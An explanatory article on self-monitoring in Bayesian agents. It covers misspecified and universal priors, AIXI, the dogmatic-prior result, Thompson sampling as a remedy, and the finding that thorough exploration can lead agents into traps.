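# Self-monitoring in AI agents: detecting internal disagreement and misspecified priors

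## What are an agent's prior, its models and its disagreements?

In AI theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation, often with a numerical reward. It does not know in advance how its environment will respond, so one standard design, Bayesian learning, gives it many candidate models of the environment, a weight for each, and a rule for updating the weights from experience. The starting weights are the agent's prior. Self-monitoring means checking, from the agent's own models, weights and record of forecasts, whether its beliefs are fit to act on. They may be unfit because the prior gave the true model little or no weight. They may also be temporarily unfit because models that fit the past about equally well disagree about what the next action will do.

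### Models, weights and Bayes' rule

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines an environment as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns a probability for every possible next observation. Each candidate description is a hypothesis of that form, called a world-model. The agent's prior is the set of weights it gives the models before any data arrive, and its posterior is the set of weights afterwards. The weighted average of all the models' forecasts is a single forecast called the mixture.

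Suppose a warehouse robot can send parcels down a chute, and each parcel arrives intact or broken. The robot has three models of the chute, and the first parcel breaks.

| Model | Chance of breakage | Prior weight | Prior × chance | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chute | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Worn chute | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Damaged chute | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.30, which is the mixture's forecast of breakage before the parcel went down. Dividing each entry by 0.30 gives the posterior. With the new weights the mixture puts the chance that the next parcel breaks at 0.54. In symbols, Bayes' rule is

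w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

where ν is a model, x is what the agent has observed, w(ν) is the model's prior weight, ν(x) is the probability that the model gave to x, and ξ(x) is the mixture's probability for x, the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all the models.

A model with a prior weight of zero keeps that weight whatever x is, because the right-hand side is zero whenever w(ν) is zero. Suppose we add a fourth model to the table, "the chute is blocked and every parcel breaks", with a prior weight of zero. After a thousand breakages in a row, its weight is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the resulting advice to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that its members might be mistaken.

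A prior that seems to cover every possibility can still give some of them zero probability. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with an old example about ravens, in which the unknown is the fraction of ravens that are black. If the prior is spread evenly over every fraction from 0 to 1, each individual fraction has zero probability, including 1, which represents "all ravens are black". After n black ravens have been seen in a population of N, the probability that every remaining raven is black is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand black ravens in a population of a million. The same prior still predicts the colour of the next raven very well, because the fractions just below 1 together have positive probability and give almost the same prediction. Giving the true model zero probability therefore does harm only where the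 neighbouring models lead to different decisions.

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior weight, but not a zero one. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of one in a billion, its only rival has the rest, and each observation is twice as probable under the true model. Dividing Bayes' rule for the true model by Bayes' rule for its rival cancels ξ(x), so the odds for the true model after n observations are very nearly 2ⁿ divided by a billion. Since 2²⁹ is about 537 million and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, the true model overtakes its rival at the thirtieth observation. After ten more, it is ahead by about a thousand to one.

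Evidence can be much weaker than two to one, though. The blocked-chute model predicts each breakage with probability 1 and the damaged-chute model with probability 0.9, so each broken parcel favours the blocked chute by only ten to nine. If the blocked-chute model starts at one in a billion, with the other weights as in the table, it becomes the most probable model only after 175 consecutive breakages.

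In pure forecasting, this causes only modest error. Hutter shows that the mixture's total expected error over all time is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model and error is the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities. The bound is 0.69 for a weight of one half and 20.7 for a weight of one in a billion. It holds only if the true model is in the set.

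### Realizability and grain of truth

That proviso is called realizability, the assumption that the true model is among the agent's models and has positive prior weight. Most of the guarantees in this subject depend on it. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simple reason to doubt it, which is that the agent's hypotheses have to fit inside its head and the universe is too big to fit there.

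*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes prediction from action when realizability fails. Even when no model is true, the mixture's cumulative prediction loss exceeds that of any one of its models by at most the logarithm of one over that model's weight. A model with a weight of one eighth can therefore beat the mixture by at most three bits in total, however long the sequence runs. But even the agent's best model may be poor. When the chute is blocked, the damaged-chute model loses about 0.15 bits on every parcel indefinitely, and a mixture without a blocked-chute model does no better in the long run. The existing optimality results for actions all assume realizability, so they don't provide even a guarantee relative to the agent's best model when no model is true.

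"Grain of truth" is a closely related term from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in an infinitely repeated game who start with private beliefs about each other's strategies. Beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent has chosen. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, in that case, the players eventually predict the play accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by switching strategy alone.

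MIRI's talk has a version with a number in it, and it is the more useful one for an agent that monitors itself. Let Q be the prior that the agent has and P the prior that it ought to have. The grain-of-truth condition is that, for some fixed k and for every possibility f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

If the right prior, P, assigns a blocked chute a probability of 1 in 100 and the robot's prior, Q, assigns it 1 in 10,000, k must be at least 100. If Q assigns it zero, no finite k satisfies the condition. The condition limits how far the agent can underestimate a danger, because an event's probability under P is at most k times its probability under Q. With k = 100, a robot that must keep the chance of disaster below 1 per cent has to keep its own estimate below 0.01 per cent. The agent does not know P, so it cannot work out k from its own beliefs, and its designer has to assume a value.

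When P puts all its weight on a single true model, the condition says that this model has weight at least 1/k, which is a quantitative form of realizability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives the matching bound for games. If the true environment has weight w in a player's beliefs, the true probability of any event is at most 1/w times the probability that the player's mixture assigns to it.

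The assumption is harder to meet when agents have to model one another, or themselves. Kim and Lee (2026) encounter this difficulty in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, where an agent predicts the rewards that follow its own actions. Its set of predictors has to contain the correct one, but which predictor is correct depends on the agent's behavior, which in turn depends on the whole set.

### The universal prior and AIXI

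One answer to the fear of leaving something out is to include every model that a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in the 1960s, together with a way of sharing out the weight. The universal prior gives a model ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the model's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Simple models therefore start ahead, and no computable model starts at zero. A model whose shortest program is 30 bits longer than its rival's begins with roughly a billionth of the rival's weight, so by the arithmetic above it needs about thirty two-to-one observations to draw level, one for each bit. Hutter's error bound becomes K(μ) · ln 2 for a true environment μ: the agent pays for the complexity of the world it happens to be in.

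Program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translation program, a constant that Hutter regards as small for natural choices. The choice of language matters much more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts.

AIXI is the agent that Marcus Hutter built on this prior in 2000. Kim and Lee define it in one line, as the agent that takes the best action in the mixture:

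next action = the a that maximises V(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and V(h, a) is the highest expected sum of discounted future rewards that any plan starting with action a can achieve, using the universal mixture's probabilities. To find it, AIXI takes the mixture's probability for each observation that could follow a, considers the best next action after each of those, and so on into the future. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may do better in any particular environment.

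Both are uncomputable ideals. No program can work out K for every model. AIXI is harder still to compute. Leike proved that even a procedure that can keep revising its answer before settling cannot find AIXI's exact choices, although such procedures do exist for agents that come arbitrarily close to its expected reward. Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force approximations people can write down need rapidly growing computing power for small gains. AIXI is still worth studying because it is defined with unlimited computing power, so any failure comes from its prior or its rule for acting. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, it falls outside the set of models its prior covers.

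### Doubt, omission and too little weight

An agent whose forecasts are poor may be in any of three conditions, and they call for different remedies.

In ordinary doubt, the true model is in the set with a reasonable weight, but the agent needs more data to pick it out. The robot in the table is in ordinary doubt if the chute is damaged. The damaged-chute model starts at 0.1, rises to 0.3 after one breakage and reaches 0.5 after a second, and more data will settle the question.

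If the chute is blocked and the robot has no model of a blocked chute, its prior omits the truth. After twenty breakages, the damaged-chute model holds 99.998 per cent of the weight. From the weights alone, the robot cannot distinguish this posterior from one that favours the right model. Weights are relative and always add up to one, so the least bad model gets nearly all the weight even when every model is poor. The winning model's forecasting record reveals the problem. That model gave a run of a hundred breakages a probability of about one in 38,000, which its weight does not reflect. A separate literature examines whether an agent can turn such a record into a reliable test of its prior.

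A prior can also include the truth but give it too little weight, as when the blocked-chute model starts at one in a billion. Bayes' rule will correct this after 175 breakages, which is only a nuisance if the parcels hold paper towels. But if the first parcel holds a donor organ, the correction comes too late, and the robot has entered a trap, a state from which an agent can never recover its lost prospects. Whether a weight is too small therefore depends on how strongly each observation favors one model over another and on how soon a mistake becomes permanent. The term "misspecified prior" covers both this case and a prior that omits the truth entirely.

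### Disagreement, and three ways to respond

The mixture's single forecast hides how much the agent's models differ. After the first breakage, the robot in the table forecast a 54 per cent chance of another by combining models that put the chance at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A robot with a single model that put the chance at 0.54 would make the same forecast. Disagreement is the measured difference between what an agent's models or modules forecast or recommend in the same situation. It can be measured in several ways, which can give different results. The agent can calculate disagreement without knowing which model is right, which makes it a natural internal alarm. AIXI has no such alarm. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores when learning more would raise its expected reward, and that otherwise a model that disagrees with the rest counts only in proportion to its weight.

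An agent that detects a problem with its beliefs can revise them, refuse an action or defer. It usually revises them by applying Bayes' rule to new data. This is enough for ordinary doubt, but it cannot raise a model's weight above zero once that weight is zero. For that, the agent needs a separate step that adds models or changes the prior.

Refusal means declining an action because of what it might do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set of models. If one of them is correct, the highest probability of harm that any of them forecasts is at least as high as the true one, so an agent that uses the highest forecast will not underestimate the danger. Because some models are more credible than others, the paper's rule also takes account of their posterior weights. A common way to do this is to consult only the plausible set, the models with enough posterior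 weight for the agent to take them seriously. Suppose the robot may use the chute only when the chance of breakage is below one half. Before the first parcel, the mixture forecasts 0.30, so a robot that relies on the mixture may use the chute. A robot that uses the highest forecast in the plausible set must refuse if a weight of 0.1 counts as plausible, because the damaged-chute model forecasts 0.9. Refusing is safe only if leaving the parcel on the shelf is safe, and the robot learns nothing about the chute by refusing.

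An agent that defers lets a mentor choose, meaning a person or trusted policy that can act for the agent when asked. The mentor's answer may also settle a question that the agent's own models could not. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the need with a parable about an army's neural network. The network told Soviet tanks from American ones with suspicious ease, until researchers noticed that every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud. A system with both a "brightness" model and a "shape" model would get the same answer from each on all of those pictures, but different answers for an American tank on a sunny day. It could then ask a person to label that picture, and the label would rule out the brightness model.

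The method works only if the network includes the shape model, which disagrees with the brightness models. If the network had only brightness models, they would all label the sunlit American tank as Soviet. The robot with no blocked-chute model has the same problem after twenty breakages. It has only one plausible model left, so if it calls the mentor only when plausible models disagree, it will never call.

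## Which possibilities does a universal prior rule out?

The warehouse robot had no model of a blocked chute because nobody thought to include one. A universal prior prevents that kind of oversight by giving some weight to every model a computer could run. Models that no computer could run still get zero weight, and people disagree about whether an agent loses anything by excluding them.

### The alien box

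The standard example of a problem no computer can solve is the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if H's answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, its behaviour makes H's answer about it wrong, so H cannot exist. A device that answered every such question correctly would be a halting oracle.

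Wei Dai (2005), in the mailing list post *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who offer to sell halting oracles to Earth. They explain that some laws of physics are not computable, and that their black boxes use this to answer one halting question an hour. They provide a free sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no fault, but the AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Because the AI has a universal prior, it declares that halting oracles have zero probability of existing, and that the sample must have answered every question correctly by pure chance.

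The universal prior weights each model by the length of its shortest program. No program computes "this box always answers correctly", so that hypothesis gets zero weight, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it afterwards. Dai objects that people would be sceptical of the aliens at first, but evidence could persuade them that the aliens might be telling the truth. If so, the universal prior does not capture what people mean by learning from experience.

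The AI has explanations other than luck. A box containing an enormous table of answers would pass the same tests, and so would a very fast computer that gives up after a time limit. Both have positive weight. In replies titled *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Goertzel (2005) and Finney (2005) doubted that anyone could tell such a box from a true oracle. Goertzel argued that no evidence a finite mind can understand distinguishes "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", so the mind should give both the same probability. Finney worried about the tests. If the scientists set a problem they have already solved, success shows only that the box is at least as powerful as they are. If they set one whose answer they can check quickly, success might mean only that P equals NP, which means that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

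Dai suggested using the box to search for a proof that settles whether P equals NP, which is an open question, and testing it on hard problems constructed from known solutions. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out Finney's rival explanation, but neither that proof nor any finite number of tests could rule out the giant table. Finney added that a box able to solve every problem anyone gives it is probably worth the money even if it isn't an oracle.

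### Stronger priors have the same gap

Basing the prior on a stronger computer, one with a built-in halting oracle, would give the alien box a positive weight but still rule out more powerful boxes. Turing's argument also applies to the new machines, which cannot solve their own halting problem. *Embedded Agency* describes the resulting hierarchy, in which each type of machine can answer halting questions about the types below it but not about its own. Whichever type a designer chooses, the prior gives zero weight to a box from the next level up.

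Dai had earlier proposed skipping the hierarchy by measuring complexity in the language of set theory instead of in programs. A description l symbols long, in an alphabet of n symbols, would contribute n^(−l) to the weight of whatever it describes. This prior covers halting oracles, since set theory can define them, but it cannot cover a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the device has no finite description in the language of set theory and its weight is zero.

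Dai later collected this argument and others in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, where a commenter objected that such a device is inconceivable. The commenter argued that if the device could answer every question about the universe, someone could ask whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer would be right. An agent would then be correct to give the device zero probability. Dai replied that the device only has to settle sentences of the logic, which do not mention the device. The commenter then tried to define a substitute inside the logic that reports a sentence as true when it holds in every set. Dai answered that the two devices might differ on the denial of the axioms of set theory, if those axioms hold for the universe of sets as a whole but within no single set. The commenter doubted that this is so, and the exchange ended with both saying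 that the question was beyond their expertise.

A second argument, which does not depend on a choice of logic, comes from Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" is paradoxical because it defines that integer in ten. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, applied the paradox to priors. For any prior P, let x be the first object, in alphabetical order, to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions ought to give x a probability far above 1/3^^^3, but P by construction gives it a lower one.

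The usual objection is that the description gives no way to compute x, so it is no reason for a prior over programs to assign x more probability. Dai answered that nobody can rule out that physics allows a device that finds x for us. Another commenter thought that in such a world we should redefine "computable" to include whatever the device can do. That would give a stronger prior, but we could then use the same argument to construct a new x for it.

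Abram Demski asked whether the paradox depends on treating description length as the only source of probability, and Dai showed that it does not. For any prior P, one can build a rival prior P′ that gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object whose probability under P is below 1/3^^^n, for each n, and scales down everything else so that the total is 1. Relative to P′, P underestimates the probability of these objects by a factor that grows without limit, so no finite k is large enough to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Every prior therefore fails to cover some other prior, but it is still disputed whether an agent ever needs that other prior.

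### The reply that only forecasts matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, told Dai that the universal prior is meant to predict as well as any computable forecasting method, and that it does not assume the universe is computable. As far as anyone knows, a scientist reasoning about uncomputable physics is still carrying out a computation, which is one of the models in the mixture. The bound on prediction loss does not require realizability, so if the scientist's method can be written as a 100-bit program, the mixture's total loss will never exceed the scientist's by more than about 100 bits.

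Hutter makes the same case with a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. The exact model of the coin has zero weight in the universal mixture. But a rule that forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2) converges to the coin's bias, whatever it is. The rule is a short program, so the universal mixture predicts as well as the rule does, up to a constant that does not grow with the number of tosses. Hutter proves that the same bound holds against any computable mixture, in any environment, computable or not.

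The bound also affects what the AI in Dai's story should expect. Suppose the scientists ask the box whether each of the first million programs in a numbered list ever stops. Anyone who knew how many of them stop could work out which ones by running them all side by side until that many had stopped, because the rest never will. Writing down the count takes about 20 bits, so the mixture includes a program that contains the right count and produces all million answers, with a length of about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead. A forecaster who treated each answer as a coin toss would lose a million bits, while the mixture loses about 20 plus the overhead. The AI would therefore come to expect correct answers from the box and would have no grounds for calling them luck, even though it would still deny that the box was an oracle.

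Dai accepted the bound on forecasts but argued that it does not carry over to decisions. One of his examples uses the busy beaver numbers, where BB(n) is the longest that any program of size n can run before stopping. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function. The sequence in the example has BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on one pays 1/2¹⁰⁰ for certain, and a bet on zero pays 1 if a zero arrives. Someone who understands the sequence can prove that always betting on one beats always betting on zero in the long run. An agent with a universal prior gives zero a probability above 1/2¹⁰⁰ in rounds with a simple description, such as the round that would make the current run twice as long as the last. It therefore keeps betting on zero in those rounds. Those bets fail, and over infinitely many rounds the agent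 falls behind without limit.

Each failed bet loses only 1/2¹⁰⁰, so this would not matter in practice. But it shows that a bounded loss in forecasting is compatible with an unbounded loss in bets, which is consistent with the lack of any guarantee for AIXI's actions when no model is true. A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* pointed out that games of this kind only require the player to guess, which leaves out something more important. If the universe contains a halting oracle, an AI with a universal prior would have to find it and use it for its own goals. The commenter could not think of a game that tests whether the AI would do this as well as a person.

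### The digits of omega

The hardest case for the reply is a variant of the alien story in which the aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box. On the sheet are a thousand binary digits, which the aliens say are the first thousand digits of Chaitin's omega. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* (Stay, 2005) defines omega as the halting probability of a universal machine, which is the chance that the machine stops if coin tosses supply its program. Anyone who knew the first n digits could work out which programs of up to n bits halt, and no program much shorter than n bits can print those digits. People check the first few digits quickly and a few more over the next generations, and all of them are correct.

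An agent that has not seen the sheet will assign a probability near one half to each possible value of omega's next digit, however many digits it already knows, because the digits have no pattern that a program could exploit. A human who is convinced that the sequence is omega predicts no better, because they still don't know the next digit.

The agent will learn to trust the sheet after a modest run of successful checks, much as a person would. Some people have mistakenly claimed that it would keep giving even odds that the next digit on the sheet will prove correct. But "Each check will agree with the sheet" is a simple computable rule, and the agent has already read the sheet. If the rule takes 30 bits to state, the mixture loses at most about 30 bits over all thousand checks, whereas a forecaster that always gave even odds would lose a thousand.

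The agent cannot give any weight to the reason the sheet is reliable. Nobody can check most of the thousand digits. A person who thinks they are probably all correct may hold a truer belief about them than the agent can, but neither can win a bet on a digit that nobody will ever verify. This limitation matters to someone who wants an agent's beliefs to be true, though someone who cares only about observations can reasonably say that nothing is missing.

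### An agent that denies an assassination

A prior does more damage when it gives zero weight to something ordinary. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an agent that gives zero prior probability to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If this agent had been in charge of security in Dallas in 1963, it would have sent the bodyguards home because it would have been certain that he could not be assassinated. Just after the shooting, it would have concluded that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a double or an actor.

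From then on its forecasts gradually improve. At first the agent expects the conspirators to confess or make a mistake. When they never do, it concludes that the conspiracy is extremely thorough, so the next piece of evidence will probably also point to an assassination. If it investigates for long enough, it may give up the conspiracy as well. Suppose that each investigation has a 1 per cent chance of exposing any conspiracy that exists. Suppose also that the agent's only other explanation, which began a million times less probable, is a miracle in which Lee Harvey Oswald fired and missed, and the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. After 1,375 investigations that find nothing, the miracle becomes more probable than the conspiracy. The agent then looks for other miracles, finds none, and concludes that this one will never recur. Its forecasts now almost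 match those of someone who believes the history books.

This recovery is possible only if the agent gives positive weight to a substitute for the truth, a model in which a different past leads to the same present. The agent in Armstrong's example has models involving conspiracies and miracles that can fill this role. The robot without a blocked-chute model has no substitute, so its forecasts stay at 0.9 forever. A universal prior includes a great many substitutes, which is why the AI in Dai's story can end up forecasting so well.

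Almost all of the harm happens before the recovery. Sending the bodyguards home is a trap in the strict sense, because later evidence can't undo the president's death. During the conspiracy stage, the agent would also treat honest witnesses as liars and waste effort trying to expose innocent people.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to this fault once the agent has had time to adapt. A tester who scores the agent's forecasts decades later will find nothing wrong, because the false belief affects only decisions that depend on the past itself. For example, the agent would have to acquit Oswald of murder. To find the fault in time, a tester would need to examine the weights or try the agent on simulated events of the excluded kind before it has any real responsibility.

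### An agent smaller than its world

The universal prior also rules out worlds that contain the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of it in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to understand. A full model of Emmy's world would have to include a full model of Emmy, which would leave no room in her head for the rest of the world. AIXI is in Alexei's position, since it can consider every computable environment only because it is bigger than all of them. An agent that someone builds will be in Emmy's position.

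Emmy might still know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, since both could have short descriptions, but she could not work out most of their consequences. Bayes' rule needs a probability from each model for each observation, so a model whose forecasts she cannot calculate is of little use for learning. The world may also respond to what she believes. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, where the builders will see the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however much computing power the mapmaker has.

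If no model in the set is true, the bound on total prediction loss still holds, but many other guarantees may fail. The posterior can oscillate between models forever, and the agent's probabilities may not match how often events occur. Its estimate of a simple average can be wrong by any amount, and it may misidentify causes. An agent that monitors itself by watching its posterior therefore cannot assume that the posterior will converge. Methods for acting safely when no model is true must start from weaker assumptions.

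### Uncomputable or dependent on language

The reply about forecasts relied on a mixture that contains every computable way of predicting. That mixture can't itself be computed, so a real agent would have to use a computable approximation. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this creates a dilemma, because defenders of the universal prior answer two standard objections in ways that conflict.

The first complaint is that program length depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", the first program may be the longer one. After seeing ten zeros, agents using these two languages could make opposite forecasts. Defenders reply that the difference disappears with enough data. All universal priors give zero probability to the same events,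 and by a standard theorem of Bayesian statistics, forecasts from priors that agree on this will almost surely converge.

The other complaint is that the universal prior is uncomputable. Agents can approximate it, but every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. The sequence is built one binary digit at a time, always using whichever digit the prior makes less likely given the digits before it. Because the prior is computable, so is the sequence. The prior gives each digit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first 30 digits together a probability of at most one in a billion, and this probability approaches zero as the sequence continues.

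Two approximations can therefore exclude different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them. A later theorem shows that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data. A designer can choose a prior that guarantees convergence but that no agent can use, or a usable prior whose dependence on language may never disappear. Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would restore convergence, but would rule out some computable worlds in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

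Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold uncomputable beliefs, since it can represent and act on only what it can compute. This doubt counts against one possible reply, that the agent's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them.

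## Can a prior that rules nothing out still mislead an agent for ever?

Suppose an agent could use a universal prior and its environment were computable. The true model would have positive weight, and the mixture's forecasts would converge on the truth. The agent could still act badly for ever, because it tests its forecasts only for the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow almost any rule a designer chooses.

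### The dogmatic prior

The construction begins with a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every possible history. This can be any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing". Leike and Hutter then take an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, and define a new environment, ν, which produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent obeys π. The first time the agent departs from π, it enters a state they call hell, where the reward is zero, the lowest possible, for ever.

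The designer then picks a small positive number ε and mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every model that had positive weight in ξ still has positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. Once we scale the weights to add up to one, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε).

The theorem applies to any history in which the agent has followed π so far. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the value of a plan is the discounted average of its expected rewards. If the value of continuing to follow π is above ε under ξ, then the action π prescribes is the only optimal action under ξ′.

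Suppose the warehouse robot can carry parcels down the stairs, which earns 0.3 per step, or use the chute, which earns 0.9. Let π be "always take the stairs" and let ε be 0.05, which gives ν a weight of 0.952 and ξ a weight of 0.048. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose ξ already predicts both rewards correctly.

| Action | Value under ν | Value under ξ | Value under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
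| Chute | 0 | 0.9 | 0.043 |

The robot takes the stairs. Even if ξ gave the chute the highest possible value, 1, the chute's value under ξ′ would be only 0.048. The general proof works the same way. Disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, while obeying has the same value under both hypotheses and therefore in the mixture. The robot will stop taking the stairs only if it comes to expect almost no reward from them.

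The evidence the robot gathers cannot correct this belief. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens on the stairs, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.952 and 0.048 even after a million trips. Any reward from the chute would refute ν, but the robot never goes down it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns the true value of its own policy. The robot correctly expects 0.3 from the stairs, but it has no comparable guarantee that its estimate for the chute is right.

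This can happen even if the true model doesn't start with a tiny weight. The robot's prior ξ′ satisfies the grain-of-truth condition relative to ξ with k = 21, since it gives every event at least 1/21 of the probability that ξ gives it. That stops the robot from greatly underestimating a danger, but it places no useful limit on how far the robot can overestimate one. Adopting the dogmatic prior amounts to switching to a programming language in which ordinary programs are about five bits longer. A forecaster who made the switch would lose at most about five bits in total, whereas the robot loses 0.6 of reward at every step, for ever.

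Leike later proved the theorem for sets of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a punishing version that has a much larger weight. The effect also appears in simulation. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes an agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it in a corner for the whole run. It stays there for a reward of −1 at each step because it expects −5 if it leaves, although its world contains no traps.

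These results also weaken the claim that AIXI is optimal. An AIXI agent earns the highest average reward under its own prior, even if that prior is dogmatic. But if we score the dogmatic agent under another universal prior, its average can be close to the lowest any agent could get. Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind such priors unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A designer could require short translations to and from some reference language, but would then have to justify the choice of reference.

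One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the agent to worlds where it can always return to any state. A Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead will then eventually act optimally, because its models no longer include hell, but they also leave out any real traps.

### What the agent can notice

If the robot checks its past forecasts, it will find nothing wrong, because it expected 0.3 from the stairs and got 0.3. Tests that depend on surprise therefore cannot detect a dogmatic prior.

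The robot can instead compare its hypotheses' forecasts for actions it has not taken. They agree about the stairs, but for the chute one forecasts 0 and the other 0.9, a difference the robot can calculate without going near the chute. It can also calculate how much information it would gain from a trip by the chute. The first reward would show which hypothesis is right, so the expected gain equals the robot's present uncertainty, which is 0.28 bits. Another trip by the stairs would give it no information about which hypothesis is right.

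The comparison fails if the robot ignores hypotheses with little weight. If it considers only those with weight above 0.1, it drops ξ and finds no conflict. Finding a conflict shows the robot that its choice depends on a belief its current behaviour will never test, but not which hypothesis is right. A robot that has never driven off a loading dock, and rightly expects disaster if it does, may have the same pattern of forecasts.

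Acting on the most pessimistic hypothesis would make the problem worse here. The robot would value the chute at 0 instead of 0.043, so it would stay on the stairs even if their reward were only 0.01. Pessimism protects an agent whose prior understates a danger, but the dogmatic prior makes the robot expect a danger that does not exist.

### Exploration as a cure

The robot would recover if something made it try the chute. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) offered Thompson sampling as a way to do this, and so as an answer to bad priors. The agent draws one model at random, with probability equal to the model's posterior weight, and follows the policy that would be best if that model were true. It follows that policy for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contains nearly all the reward it cares about,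 and then draws again. If each reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before, about 300 steps contain 95 per cent of the total.

If we treat ν and ξ as the robot's only two models, it draws ξ with probability 0.048 each time. The chance of drawing ν fifty times in a row is about 9 per cent, so the robot will probably try the chute within fifty draws, and its first reward there eliminates ν.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value available to it approaches zero in every environment in its set. The proof requires realizability, which means that the true model starts with some weight. That weight then never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing the true model and learns about the best policy. If a false model predicts a higher value, the agent tests that prediction when it draws the model, and the prediction fails. The theorem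 doesn't limit how long this process takes, and a true model with a weight of one in a billion could take about a billion draws to come up.

"The best value available" means the best the agent can achieve from its current situation. An agent in a trap has no good options left, so it counts as optimal. To bound the losses an agent accumulates from the start, Leike and colleagues must also assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

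### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They considered agents that are certain to approach the best available value in every computable environment, and assumed that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward for ever. Under these conditions, every event either happens or eventually moves out of the agent's reach. The agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

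The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it presses a red button nine times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but would give it maximal reward for ever after a tenth press. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment has to do well in that one too, so it must press the button again. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, and to any computable course of action that the agent keeps getting the chance to take. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is 0.7 per cent, and that chance approaches zero as the presses continue.

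Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee, but Cohen and colleagues prove nearly the same result for agents of that kind. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

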